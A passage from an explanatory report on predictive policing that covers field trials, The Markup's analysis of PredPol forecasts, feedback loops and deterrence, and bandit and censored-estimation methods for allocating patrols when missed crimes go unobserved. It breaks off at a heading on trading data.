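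The experiment ran for a year from November 2017. The researchers split each of the city's six police zones in half and alternated extra patrols between the halves each week. The patrols covered 36 squares a week, each 500 feet on a side and together about 0.5 percent of the city. Half were chronic hot spots, which the researchers chose by averaging serious violence over the previous year. The other half were temporary hot spots, where a neural network predicted that crime would rise above its usual level. Forecast squares in the other half of each zone served as the comparison, and the police did not know their locations.

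Fitzpatrick and colleagues found that patrolled hot spots had 24 fewer serious violent crimes over the year than the comparison squares, a reduction of 25.3 percent. Only foot patrols had a statistically significant effect. They found no sign that crime had moved to nearby squares.

Officers made over 24,000 patrols, and police analysts counted only four arrests during the patrols or in the half hour after them. Two were for minor drug offences, and two followed emergency calls about domestic disturbances. Under department policy, officers were supposed to talk to residents and avoid strict enforcement of minor offences. These instructions may have limited feedback as much as the choice of crimes did, because patrols that produce almost no arrests add little to arrest records. The arrest count does not cover stops or other records.

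The two forecasting methods also differed in how often they selected the same places. Over the year, chronic hot spots covered 1.8 percent of the city and temporary ones 9.0 percent, although the police patrolled equal numbers of each. A force can therefore spread patrols by forecasting changes in crime instead of its level. However, patrols at temporary hot spots prevented only five of the 24 crimes, because there was less crime there to prevent.

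Like the Los Angeles trial, this experiment did not measure whether forecasts drifted. Unlike ordinary deployments, however, it produced a record of the same kinds of places with and without extra patrols, using a weekly alternation that did not depend on the latest crimes.

### The leaked PredPol forecasts

Researchers helped run the Los Angeles and Pittsburgh experiments, whereas the forecasts that reporters found on PredPol's server show what the software recommended in everyday use. The Markup's 2021 analysis matched these forecasts to census block groups, which are areas of roughly 600 to 3,000 people. In 20 of the 38 jurisdictions, most white residents lived in block groups that received fewer forecasts than the median or none at all. The same was true of Black residents in four jurisdictions and of Latino residents in seven.

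For all eleven departments that supplied arrest records, the block groups with the most forecasts had more arrests per resident than the jurisdiction as a whole. In Salisbury, Maryland, they had nearly seven times as many. A feedback loop would produce this pattern, but so would police making arrests where crime was concentrated. Data from a single period cannot distinguish between these explanations.

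The Markup found that arrest rates in forecast areas were about the same on days when PredPol forecast a crime there and on days when it did not, which is evidence against a fast feedback loop. Either officers were not following the forecasts or following them did not lead to more arrests. The Markup could not tell which, because almost every department refused to release records of when officers had visited the areas.

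Police made 121 arrests in less than three years at Buena Vista, a low-income housing complex in Elgin, Illinois, some for minor offences such as trespassing by people the complex had banned. The department's deputy chief told The Markup that the PredPol algorithm used these incidents, along with emergency calls. PredPol issued 2,900 forecasts for the complex over 29 months, compared with 154 for a mostly white area about four miles away. But the deputy chief also said that officers were there because of other police programmes, not the forecasts. Patrols therefore affected the forecasts, but there is no evidence that the forecasts brought officers to the complex.

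PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, called the reporters' data "erroneous" and "incomplete". He said one department had created duplicate shifts and at least 20 departments' files included forecasts made after their contracts had ended. The Markup had already removed forecasts outside the contract dates. On the racial differences, MacDonald said the software reflected reported crime and helped protect the neighbourhoods most at risk.

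That defence cannot be dismissed, since residents of high-crime areas may want more patrols. But PredPol's founders had estimated in 2018 that its algorithm would have sent two to four times as many patrols to Latino residents of Indianapolis as to white residents. They also developed a version that spread patrols more evenly but was less accurate. MacDonald said the company had not adopted it because doing so would reduce protection where victimisation was highest.

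### Plainfield, New Jersey

Plainfield was the only city to give The Markup more than a few days of patrol data. The software made 23,760 forecasts for the city between February and December 2018, and officers visited the predicted location during the forecast period for only 129 of them. Police officials said even these visits were coincidences. But a former Plainfield sergeant had praised the product on the company's website and said he trained more than 100 officers to use it.

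The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) set aside the 129 visited boxes, because a patrol might have prevented the crime the software had forecast. It then checked whether the police had recorded a crime of the right type in each remaining box during the right shift. It allowed some margin for imprecise addresses. The results were poor:

| Forecast crime | Forecasts checked | Forecasts that matched a recorded crime | Recorded crimes that a forecast matched |
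|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery or aggravated assault | 5,722 | 0.6% | 20 of 139 |
| Burglary | About 10,100 | 0.1% | 8 of 116 |

The percentages in the third column are low partly because the software issued 80 forecasts a day, while the city recorded only about 1.1 crimes a day of the types it forecast. Even if every crime had matched one forecast, only 1.4 percent of forecasts would have been right. The share of crimes that the software predicted is more informative, and across all forecast types it was 34 out of 336, or about 10 percent. Geolitica, as the company was by then called, did not respond to the findings.

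Plainfield's data cannot show what happens when officers follow the forecasts. Of the boxes that officers visited, 81 were for the crime types in the table, and none had a matching crime. At the success rates for unvisited boxes, about 0.3 matches would be expected, so chance explains the result as well as deterrence does. Plainfield does show that a department can pay for predictive software without using it to direct patrols, in which case the software cannot start a feedback loop.

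### How deterrence changes the loop

In the urn model, patrols find crime but don't prevent any. If patrols also deter offenders, they can lower the number of incidents that victims report while raising the number that officers discover.

Suppose that without patrols, districts A and B would each have 100 burglaries and 100 drug offences a month. Victims report half of the burglaries that occur. Each patrol deters 5 burglaries and discovers 5 drug offences a month, with no overlap between patrols. Patrols do not deter drug offences. The police start with eight patrols in A and two in B.

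In A, patrols deter 40 burglaries, and victims report 30 of the remaining 60. In B, patrols deter 10, and victims report 45 of the remaining 90. Officers discover 40 drug offences in A and 10 in B.

| Records the software uses | Records in A | Records in B | A's next share of patrols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglary reports | 30 | 45 | 40% |
| Drug discoveries | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| Both together | 70 | 55 | 56% |

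If the software divides the next month's patrols in proportion to drug discoveries, district A keeps 80 percent of the patrols indefinitely. If it uses burglary reports instead, A's share drops to 40 percent, rises to 53 percent the month after and then settles at 50 percent, because deterrence corrects the imbalance. If it uses both kinds of record, A's share also approaches 50 percent, because in this example the burglary reports always provide some information from the district with fewer patrols.

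The correction can go too far when crime is unequal. If A would have 120 burglaries without patrols and B would have 80, the proportional rule would give A 60 percent of patrols. Software that uses burglary reports settles at 57.6 percent, because patrols have prevented more of A's crime and made A look safer than it would be without them. To correct for this, the police would need to know how many burglaries each patrol prevents.

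Mohler and colleagues note that police may interrupt a chain of crimes and that PredPol's formula does not account for this. They suggest adding patrol times and locations to future models.

*The Effects of Local Police Surges on Crime and Arrests* estimates that in New York's "impact zones", small areas with a surge of police, reported crime fell by 12 percent and burglary by 46 percent compared with other blocks in the same precinct. But recorded weapons offences rose by about 37 percent, mainly because officers seized more knives from people they stopped. A forecast based on burglaries would have moved patrols out of these zones, while one based on weapons offences would have sent more in. However, drug offences fell by about 3 percent rather than rising like weapons offences.

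*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) found similar effects in a US jurisdiction of more than a million people that used PredPol. In November 2019 the police added two types of burglary to their forecasts, which changed the boxes that officers received. The software kept producing the old boxes in the background, so Jabri could compare boxes that officers received before the change with boxes that the old forecast produced afterwards and officers did not receive, adjusting for past crime.

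Sending officers a box reduced serious property and violent crime there by about 3 incidents per 1,000 boxes per shift, compared with an average of about 9. There was weak evidence that recorded traffic incidents rose. Jabri also found that the effect on traffic arrests fell disproportionately on Black people, whereas the Los Angeles researchers had found no racial difference in arrests overall.

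Calls about gunshots rose too, by about 0.5 per 1,000 boxes, which is about equal to the average number of such calls. Residents may be more willing to call when police are nearby, or officers may hear the shots themselves. Because these calls were an input to the forecasts, this result comes closer than any other cited here to showing patrols raising a deployed system's later forecasts. But serious crime fell by about six times as much, and most of those crimes were also inputs, so sending patrols to a box probably lowered its later forecasts. This is an inference, because Jabri had no data on where officers went and did not track the forecasts over time.

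### Rising crime in richer and poorer districts

Police forces also move officers in response to crime without using software. In 2022, Rotaru, Huang and colleagues published *Event-level prediction of urban crime reveals a signature of enforcement bias*, which examined how enforcement in Chicago responds when crime rises. They trained a model on the city's public logs of violent crimes, property crimes and arrests, and found it could forecast events a week or more ahead. They then raised the crime rate in the model and measured how its arrest forecasts changed.

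Arrests rose with crime in wealthier areas but fell in poorer areas, even though crime there did not fall, according to the summary in *Evidence of What, for Whom?* (2024). The researchers suggest that the police have too few officers to respond everywhere and prioritise wealthier neighbourhoods. An earlier version of the work, *Long-range Event-level Prediction and Response Simulation for Urban Crime and Global Terrorism* (2019), reports the same pattern in every year it analysed, over more than 15 years.

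If the finding is right, software trained on arrest records can get the direction of a change in crime wrong, as well as its size. A crime wave in a poor district would produce fewer arrests there, and the software would send patrols elsewhere. The usual concern is the opposite, that poor areas get too many patrols. A district could have both problems, with frequent arrests for minor offences and a weak response when serious crime rises.

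The evidence is indirect because the increases in crime were simulated in a model. One of the researchers, quoted by the University of Chicago, calls the model a "digital twin" of the city that can simulate such changes. A model can forecast next week's crimes well and still be wrong about how the police would respond to a hypothetical change. No police department had deployed the tool by 2024, so the study provides no evidence about feedback from the tool's forecasts.

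### Systems in use in 2025 and 2026

In the United States, SoundThinking's ResourceRouter replaced Geolitica. SoundThinking hired Geolitica's engineers but told The Markup it had not bought Geolitica's crime prediction code. It already owned HunchLab, a competing forecasting system it bought in 2018. HunchLab's creator, Robert Cheetham, said his company had tried to prevent a vicious cycle by evening out the number of forecasts each neighbourhood received.

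ResourceRouter can include elements of risk terrain modelling, which combines crime records with features of a place, such as vacant lots. These features do not change when patrols change, so they could reduce the influence of incidents that officers discover. The Markup's reporting does not establish which crime records the product uses or whether it separates these incidents from those that victims report.

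Some departments buy these platforms without the forecasts. Geolitica offered San Ramon, California, three levels of service, and only the most expensive included automated patrol guidance. The city chose the cheapest. The lower levels offered maps of where officers had spent their time, which is the kind of data needed to weight the records.

Police in the United Kingdom rely heavily on hotspot maps. Amnesty International UK's *Automated Racism* (2025) found that 32 forces had used some form of place-based crime prediction. In August 2025 the UK government announced an initial £4 million for an interactive crime map of England and Wales, due to be fully working by 2030. It said the map would use data from police, councils and social services, including the locations of past incidents and the behaviour of known offenders. The government did not explain in the announcement how the map would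 treat incidents that officers discover themselves.

The Associated Press reported in November 2025 that cameras record number plates across the United States and that a US Border Patrol algorithm flags individual cars whose origin, destination and route look suspicious. Agents may then ask local police to stop the driver, often for a minor traffic offence. The report identified the travel data the algorithm examines, but there is no public account of the examples it learned from or of whether the results of stops are fed back into it. If they are, the algorithm is learning from censored feedback.

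## Choosing patrols when missed crimes are never seen

A police force that wants to miss as few offences as possible cannot check how well it is doing, because it has no record of the offences it misses. An algorithm can still learn a good allocation of patrols if the police can observe another measure that ranks allocations in the same order as missed offences would. Whether such a measure exists depends on how patrols affect crime.

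### Learning without seeing the loss

Computer scientists call this kind of problem partial monitoring. In each round, a learner chooses an action and the environment produces an outcome. For each combination of action and outcome, one table gives the loss and another gives what the learner observes. The learner knows both tables but sees only the observation. *Efficient contextual partial monitoring with general function approximation* (2026) gives the example of a service that can answer with a weak AI model or pay to query a strong one. If it serves the weak model's answer, it never finds out whether the answer was correct.

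The usual measure of success is regret. *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring* (2025) defines it as the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best single action in hindsight. If an algorithm misses 900 offences in 100 days and the best fixed allocation would have missed 800, its regret is 100 offences, an average of one a day.

Researchers look for algorithms whose regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds $T$, so that the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. For example, if regret grows in proportion to $\sqrt T$, running the algorithm for 100 times as many rounds multiplies the total regret by ten and divides the average by ten.

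Problems with finitely many actions and outcomes fall into four classes: trivial, easy, hard and hopeless. Up to logarithmic factors, the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero in trivial problems and grows like $\sqrt T$ in easy ones and $T^{2/3}$ in hard ones. In hopeless problems it grows like $T$, so the learner may never improve. *Sequential Decision Problems with Weak Feedback* explains that a learner who never sees the losses can find the best action only if it can be inferred from the structure of the problem.

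### Idle officers as a stand-in for missed offences

In a second paper, *Decision making with limited feedback* (2018), Ensign and colleagues found such a structure in predictive policing. They assumed capped discovery, with each officer able to catch one offence per round. A force divides $k$ officers among $d$ districts, sending $a_i$ officers to district $i$, where $o_i$ offences occur. The loss is the number of missed offences:

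$$L=\sum_i\max(o_i-a_i,\,0)$$

The police see only the number they catch in each district, $\min(a_i,o_i)$. This is enough to count the officers who caught nothing:

$$F=\sum_i\max(a_i-o_i,\,0)$$

If a district has more offences than officers, it has $o_i-a_i$ missed offences and no idle officers. Otherwise it has $a_i-o_i$ idle officers and no missed offences. In both cases, missed offences minus idle officers equals $o_i-a_i$. Adding up the districts gives

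$$L-F=\sum_i o_i-\sum_i a_i=C-k$$

where $C$ is the total number of offences. No allocation can change $C$ or $k$, so an allocation that leaves two fewer officers idle also misses two fewer offences.

In the paper's example, three districts have 2, 1 and 4 offences, and the force has four officers. It sends one officer to the first district, three to the second and none to the third. The table compares this allocation with three others:

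| Officers in districts 1, 2 and 3 | Offences caught | Offences missed (hidden) | Idle officers (visible) | Missed minus idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 0 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 0, 4, 0 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 2, 1, 1 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 0, 0, 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The police do not know that the difference is 3, because they do not know that there were seven offences, but they do not need this number to calculate the regret. The paper's allocation missed two more offences than the best one, and counting its two idle officers gives the same regret.

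The argument extends beyond capped discovery, including to cases where officers overlook offences while they have time to spare. Missed offences equal total offences minus those caught, so if patrols do not change the total, catching the most offences also means missing the fewest.

### Learning from each district separately

Even if the police know the loss of today's allocation, they don't know what another allocation would have achieved. This is a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must choose among slot machines and sees only the payout of the machine played. The simplest approach treats every possible allocation as a separate machine, but there are too many. Ten officers and 20 districts allow about 20 million allocations.

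The police have more information than the gambler, because they see how many officers were idle in each district as well as in total. Researchers call this semi-bandit feedback. Ensign and colleagues used it by listing the idle officers that each district would have at each staffing level. For the example above, the list is:

| District | 0 officers | 1 officer | 2 officers | 3 officers | 4 officers |
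|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2 offences) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 (1 offence) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 (4 offences) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each allocation corresponds to one entry from each row. Sending 1, 3 and 0 officers corresponds to the entries 0, 2 and 0, which add up to the two idle officers. An algorithm that estimates each entry separately learns $d(k+1)$ numbers, or 220 for the larger force, instead of 20 million.

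A known result for semi-bandits limits regret to a constant times $\sqrt{mnT}$ when every entry is 0 or 1. Here $n$ is the number of entries and $m$ is the number that an action picks. The entries in the policing table can be as large as $k$, so Ensign and colleagues split each one into $k$ entries of 0 or 1. That gives about $k^2d$ entries, of which an allocation picks $kd$. The regret is therefore at most a constant times

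$$\sqrt{kd\cdot k^2d\cdot T}=kd\sqrt{kT}$$

Ensign and colleagues also considered a force that learns of every offence afterwards because the public reports them all. The force can then fill in the whole table after each round, and the bound becomes a constant times $kd\sqrt{T\log k}$. This assumes that patrols do not affect reporting. Ensign and colleagues left open the more realistic case in which the public reports an unknown fraction of offences.

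### What the bounds mean for a police force

Suppose a force assigns ten officers to 20 districts once a day, and the bound's unstated constant is 1. After a year, the bound on regret is about 12,000 offences. Ten officers can catch at most 3,650 offences in a year, so any allocation would meet it. The bound stays above the largest possible regret for about 4,000 days, or 11 years. Guaranteeing an average regret of no more than one offence a day takes about 1,100 years.

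If the public reported every offence, the bound would become informative after about two and a half years, and the one-offence guarantee would take about 250 years. For ten officers, full reporting only halves the bound at any given time. The guarantee is therefore weak mostly because it allows crime to change unpredictably every day, and less because missed offences are hidden. *On the Hardness of Inventory Management with Censored Demand Data* (Lugosi, 2017) reaches a similar conclusion for shops that cannot see lost sales, where censoring adds negligible regret even if demand follows no pattern.

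These are limits on the worst case, and an algorithm would probably learn faster in a city where the same districts are busy every week. The paper has no simulations to show how much faster. Its bound shows that a police force can eventually learn a good allocation, but gives no useful guarantee for a period as short as a software contract.

### The same problem in share trading

Ensign and colleagues describe their algorithm as the first of its kind for predictive policing. Agarwal, Bartlett and Dama had already solved the same mathematical problem for traders in *Optimal Allocation Strategies for the Dark Pool Problem* (2010). A dark pool's capacity for shares corresponds to the number of offences in a district.

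Ganchev and colleagues assumed that the pools' capacities were random draws from fixed distributions. Agarwal and colleagues instead let an adversary set the capacities each round after seeing the trader's earlier allocations. They argued that this suits a market in which one trader's gain is another's loss. In policing, the adversarial model would cover offenders who move to another district after seeing where patrols went.

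Their algorithm uses only whether each pool used everything it received. In policing, it would start by giving all districts equal shares of the force. After each shift, it would multiply the share of every district whose officers were all busy by a number slightly above 1, then rescale the shares to add up to the whole force. Suppose ten officers are evenly divided between two districts, A and B, and only the officers in A are all busy. If the multiplier is 1.105, A gets 5.25 officers for the next shift and B gets 4.75. This works because each extra officer in a district finds more offences until all of them are found, so a district with idle officers would gain nothing from more.

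For $V$ officers and $K$ districts, the regret is less than $3V\sqrt{T\ln K}$. With ten officers and 20 districts, this bound is fewer than 1,000 offences in the first year, or about 2.7 a day. It is far more useful than the bound from semi-bandits, but it assumes that the force can send a fraction of an officer to a district and catch a fraction of an offence.

Agarwal and colleagues also produced a version that allocates only whole units. Instead of 5.25 officers, it would send five on about three days out of four and six on the others, which catches the same number of crimes on average. But if five officers are all busy, the police cannot tell whether a sixth would have caught anything. To learn this, the algorithm has to send the extra officer somewhat more often than the plan requires, and its regret bound grows like $T^{2/3}$. Agarwal and colleagues proved that no algorithm's regret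 could grow more slowly than $\sqrt T$, but did not know whether any algorithm could achieve that rate. The reduction by Ensign and colleagues shows that one can when the number of officers is fixed.

The trading algorithms from Agarwal and colleagues did well in simulations where conditions changed. In one, the better of two pools became the worse one after 12,500 rounds, and both algorithms moved to the new best pool much faster than the two methods from Ganchev and colleagues. When conditions stayed the same for 2,000 rounds across 48 pools, a method that assumed the correct form of distribution did slightly better than Agarwal and colleagues' algorithms. They had no real dark pool data, so they used a simulator to generate the capacities.

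### What low regret leaves unsolved

An algorithm can have no regret even if its data reveal very little about crime. In the three-district example, sending 2, 1 and 1 officers keeps every officer busy, and the records would be the same if the third district had 400 offences instead of 4. The number of missed offences would rise from 3 to 399, but the best possible allocation would miss just as many, so the regret would still be zero. A force deciding whether to hire more officers would need the actual number of offences, and would have to use different methods to find it.

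The comparison with a fixed allocation can also set a low standard. Suppose ten offences occur every day, all in district A on odd days and all in district B on even days. With ten officers, every fixed allocation catches an average of five offences a day. An algorithm that does the same has no regret, although a force that noticed the pattern would catch all ten. Ensign and colleagues point out that counting idle officers still measures the loss correctly when the comparison is with the best allocation for each day, but their regret bound covers only the comparison with a fixed allocation.

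Regret is harder to interpret when offenders react to patrols. It compares how many offences the patrols caught with how many of the same offences a fixed allocation would have caught. Offenders who saw that fixed allocation every day might have chosen other places. The mathematical guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses where crime happens, but it does not estimate what would have happened under a different policy.

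Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that assuming one officer catches one offence is a simplification. A shoplifting arrest may take up an officer's whole shift, while another officer writes a dozen parking tickets. The loss also treats these offences as equally serious.

The loss does not require fairness between districts. In the example, an algorithm that minimises regret could equally send all four officers to district 3 or send 2, 1 and 1 to the three districts, because both allocations catch four offences. The first never catches offenders in districts 1 and 2, while the second catches all of them and one of the four in district 3.

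### When patrols deter offenders

The number of idle officers is misleading if patrols prevent crime. Four officers who scare off every mugger in a district catch nobody, so an algorithm that minimises idle officers would move them elsewhere, and the muggings would return. The identity fails because total crime depends on the allocation.

Verma and colleagues addressed this case with their threshold model, in which enough police presence deters every offender in a district. They called the learning problem a censored semi-bandit. Each district has a fixed probability of an offence on any day without enough police. The police know neither these probabilities nor the thresholds. The loss is the number of offences that take place, and the police see all of them.

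If all locations have the same threshold, the algorithm first has to learn how many locations the force can protect. In one of Verma and colleagues' tests, a force has seven units of patrol for 20 locations, and each location needs 0.7 units, so the force can protect ten. The algorithm doesn't need to find the exact threshold, because any threshold that lets the force protect ten locations but not eleven leads to the same best plan. It therefore has at most 20 possibilities to check.

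It tests these by giving the same amount of patrol to as many locations as possible. A single offence at one of them shows that the amount is too small. A quiet day is only weak evidence that the amount is enough, because the day might have been quiet anyway. The algorithm therefore waits for a run of quiet days before trying a smaller amount. *Censored Semi-Bandits for Resource Allocation* (2021), an extended version of the work, gives a formula for the length of this run. With 50 locations, each with at least a 10 percent chance of an offence per day, 90 percent confidence requires 39 quiet days. If the chance could be as low as 1 percent, it requires about 400. The method is therefore slow for serious crimes that are rare in any one place.

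Once the algorithm has established that it can protect ten locations, it has to find the ten with the most crime. It gets data on offences only from the ten it leaves unprotected. This is a multiple-play bandit, a known problem in which a gambler plays several machines at once and sees each payout. Verma and colleagues solved it with Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible crime rate for each location from the evidence so far and acts as if the draws were correct. Draws vary widely for locations with little evidence, so the algorithm keeps testing them. *Thompson Sampling for Repeated Newsvendor* (2025) uses the same method for a shop that has no record of demand beyond its stock.

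If thresholds differ, protecting the places with the most crime may not be best. Verma and colleagues give an example with one unit of patrol and three locations:

| Location | Chance of an offence per day without enough police | Patrol needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.45 |

Protecting location 1 prevents 0.9 offences a day and leaves 0.4 of the unit, which is too little to protect either of the other locations. Protecting locations 2 and 3 uses the whole unit and prevents 1.0 offences a day, so the best plan gives nothing to location 1, the most dangerous. Choosing which locations to protect is a knapsack problem, which involves finding the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag. Having to learn the crime rates at the same time makes it a combinatorial semi-bandit problem, because the number of protected locations can vary.

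The algorithm also has to estimate each threshold, and the precision it needs depends on how much patrol the best plan leaves unused. In this example the best plan uses all of it, so overestimating either threshold even slightly makes the plan appear to need more patrol than is available. Verma and colleagues call such cases "hopeless". When some patrol is left unused, the regret of their algorithms grows only with the logarithm of time. This is much slower than $\sqrt T$, but the result assumes that crime rates never change, whereas Ensign and colleagues allowed crime to change every day.

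Verma and colleagues tested the algorithms only on synthetic data that followed their model. The 2021 tests used 50 locations with equal thresholds or ten with differing ones, and repeated each run 100 times. Regret rose when the force had more patrols, because it protected more locations and so saw offences at fewer. When thresholds were equal, the best method began by spreading patrols over every location and dropped one location from the plan each time an offence occurred at a patrolled location. When thresholds differed, raising patrols per location in such small steps took too long, and a method that repeatedly halved the range of possible thresholds did better.

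These tests show that the algorithms work if offenders obey a sharp, constant threshold, but not whether real offenders do. Verma and colleagues leave gradual responses, adversarial offenders and similarities between neighbouring areas to later work. To learn, a real force would also have to accept offences at the places it left unprotected, a harm that the mathematics represents only as regret.

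### Extensions from 2025 and 2026

Other researchers have studied problems in which more resources make success more likely, as when longer patrols find more offences. *Learning to Allocate Resources with Censored Feedback* (Montanari, Fiegel and colleagues, 2026) combines two kinds of uncertainty. In policing terms, an offence may or may not occur in a district on a given day, and finding it takes a random amount of patrol time. If officers find it after two hours, they learn that it occurred and how long the search took. If they find nothing in three hours, they can't tell whether no offence occurred or they left too soon.

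To separate these explanations, the algorithm regularly gives each district a patrol long enough to be informative. It updates its estimates for that district only from those rounds, and only from finds made within a fixed time. Without this cut-off, offences would seem to take longer to find in districts with longer patrols, because officers there stayed long enough to find the slow ones.

The algorithm's regret grows roughly like $\sqrt T$, provided that the best allocation gives every district at least a known minimum. This condition excludes cases where the best plan leaves a district unpatrolled. Montanari and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can guarantee regret below $\sqrt{KT}/32$ for $K$ districts. For 20 districts and a year of daily patrols, that bound is only about 2.7 finds, so it doesn't rule out algorithms that learn quickly. They tested their algorithm in simulations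 based on data about students' answers and online advertising, not policing.

*Online Budget Allocation with Censored Semi-Bandit Feedback* (Bachoc, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the learner knows how the chance of success depends on the resources spent, but sees how much a success is worth only after succeeding. The worst-case regret of the paper's algorithm grows like $K\sqrt T$ for $K$ tasks and $T$ rounds, apart from logarithmic factors, and the paper proves that no algorithm can do better in general. Regret grows far more slowly if each extra unit of resources adds sufficiently less to the chance of success than the one before.

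Bachoc and colleagues proved that regret can grow in proportion to time, even with two tasks, if the learner does not know how success depends on resources. Suppose districts A and B need exactly 41.37 and 58.63 percent of patrol time before officers find anything. Any other division falls short in one district, and the police can tell from their records which one, but not by how much. They can keep getting closer to the right division without ever reaching it, and so lose one find every day.

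Verma and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the best plan leaves some patrols unused. Montanari and colleagues instead assume that search times are random and follow a distribution whose general form is known, so that a small error in the allocation causes only a small loss.

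## Estimating hidden crime counts from capped observations

The algorithms based on idle officers choose patrols without estimating how much crime there is. By contrast, Ganchev and colleagues split share orders among dark pools by estimating how likely each pool was to take a given number of shares. A police force could use the same method to estimate how many offences occur in a district on a typical day, including those its officers had no time to deal with.

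| Share trading | Policing |
|---|---|
| The client's order, which the trader must split | The officers on duty, whom the force must divide |
| A dark pool | A district |
| Shares the pool could take that day | Offences that occur that day |
| Shares sold, which cannot exceed the shares sent | Offences found, which cannot exceed the officers sent |

The method assumes that each officer can discover at most one offence and that each day's count is drawn independently from the same distribution.

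### Where to send the next officer

If the force knows these distributions, dividing the officers is simple. Let $T_i(s)$ be the probability that at least $s$ offences occur in district $i$ on a given day. If the district already has $v_i$ officers, one more will find an offence only if at least $v_i+1$ occur. The force should therefore assign officers one at a time, sending each to the district where $T_i(v_i+1)$ is highest.

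To see why this is optimal, add up the chances of success of the officers in one district. The expected number of finds is

$$E[\min(c_i,v_i)]=\sum_{s=1}^{v_i}T_i(s)$$

where $c_i$ is the number of offences. Since $T_i(s)$ never rises as $s$ increases, each extra officer in a district is at most as useful as the one before. Taking the best remaining chance each time therefore collects the largest values available across all districts, and no other division can have a higher total.

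Suppose district A has at least one offence on 90 percent of days, at least two on 60 percent and three on 30 percent, but never more than three. District B has no offences on half of all days and eight on the other half. B averages 4 offences a day and A only 1.8, yet two of four officers should go to A and two to B. The two in A have chances of 0.9 and 0.6 of finding an offence, and each officer in B has a chance of 0.5. Together they find an average of 2.5 offences a day, compared with 2.0 if all four go to B.

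Elzayn and colleagues point out that the rule works even if crime in different districts rises and falls together, because the expected total depends only on each district's own distribution. The formula printed in their paper compares $T_i(v_i+1)-T_i(v_i)$ instead, which appears to be a slip. In this example, the printed formula would send all four officers to A, where they would find 1.8 offences.

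### Kaplan–Meier estimation from ten days of records

In practice the force has to estimate $T_i(s)$ from capped counts. Here are ten invented days in one district:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officers | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Offences found | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Every officer was busy on days 1, 3, 4, 7 and 10, so the plain average of 2.0 offences a day is probably too low. Leaving out these capped days would lower the estimate further, because the other five average only 1.4.

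The Kaplan–Meier estimator uses each day for as long as it is informative. It comes from medical research, where the cap is the end of a study. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) explains it with cancer patients, some of whom were still alive when the researchers stopped following them. Those patients survived at least that long, just as a district whose four officers were all busy had at least four offences.

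The estimator works upwards one offence at a time. Among days known to have had at least $s$ offences and with more than $s$ officers, it calculates the fraction that had at least $s+1$. Multiplying these fractions gives the estimated chance of reaching each level:

| Number of offences | Informative days | Days that reached this number | Fraction | Estimated chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 10 | 9 | 9/10 | 0.90 |
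| At least 2 | 9 | 7 | 7/9 | 0.70 |
| At least 3 | 4 | 3 | 3/4 | 0.525 |
| At least 4 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.26 |

The third row shows how the method handles capped days. Seven days had at least two offences, but three of them had only two officers, so nobody knows whether a third offence occurred on those days. Three of the other four days had at least three offences. The estimator assumes that the same fraction applies to all seven, which gives 5.25 days out of ten, or 0.525. The raw records show at least three offences on only three days out of ten.

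Adding up the last column gives 2.39, the estimated number of offences that four officers would find per day. The true average could be higher, since no day had more than four officers. *The Data-Driven Censored Newsvendor Problem* notes that the estimator is undefined beyond the highest cap in the data. The last row is also unreliable because it depends on only two days. Clark and colleagues warn of the same problem at the end of survival curves, where few patients remain under observation.

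The number of officers must also be independent of that day's crime, a condition Clark and colleagues call noninformative censoring. Suppose a district has two offences on half its days and four on the other half, and the police correctly send two officers on the quiet days and five on the busy ones. The records then contain every offence, and their average of three per day is correct. But the estimator treats the quiet days as capped, estimates their counts from the busy days, and gives an average of four.

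Predictive software can cause this error by sending more officers when it expects more crime. Ganchev and colleagues proved that the estimator still works when the caps depend on earlier records, but their proof assumes each day's count is independent of those records. That assumption fails in the self-exciting model behind PredPol, because yesterday's burglaries affect both today's patrols and today's crime.

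### Trying one more officer

A force can allocate its officers without knowing the whole distribution. In the ten-day example, the chance of at least five offences cannot exceed the chance of at least four, which is about 26 percent. If the next officer would have a 40 percent chance of finding an offence elsewhere, the force has no reason to learn more about what a fifth officer would find here, provided that the 26 percent estimate is accurate.

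But an inaccurate estimate can perpetuate itself. If two unlucky days make the fourth officer look useless, the greedy rule stops sending a fourth officer, and no new data arrive to correct the estimate. Ganchev and colleagues prevent this with a small change to the estimator. For each pool, their algorithm finds a cut-off up to which it has enough data, and sets the chance just above the cut-off equal to the chance at the cut-off.

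Suppose the force has enough data for three offences but not four. The algorithm raises the estimate for four from 0.26 to 0.525. That exceeds the 40 percent chance elsewhere, so the fourth officer goes to this district. After enough such days, the cut-off moves up to four and the algorithm uses the ordinary estimate again.

Ganchev and colleagues proved that on any day when the division is not close to the best, the algorithm has at least some fixed chance of making an observation that helps to raise a cut-off. The number of cut-offs to raise is limited, so the algorithm eventually divides the order almost optimally on nearly every day. The time this takes grows polynomially, not exponentially, with the number of shares, the number of pools and the required accuracy.

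The guarantee is still of little practical use to a police force. With $V$ officers, a permitted shortfall of $\epsilon$ finds a day and an error probability of $\delta$, the algorithm accepts level $s$ as known only after

$$128\left(\frac{sV}{\epsilon}\right)^2\ln\frac{2V}{\delta}$$

informative days. For ten officers, a shortfall of half an offence and an error probability of 5 percent, even the first level takes about 307,000 days, or more than 800 years. Ganchev and colleagues expected the ordinary estimator to work well in many circumstances without these precautions, and a force would have to choose much lower cut-off requirements.

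### The test on trading data

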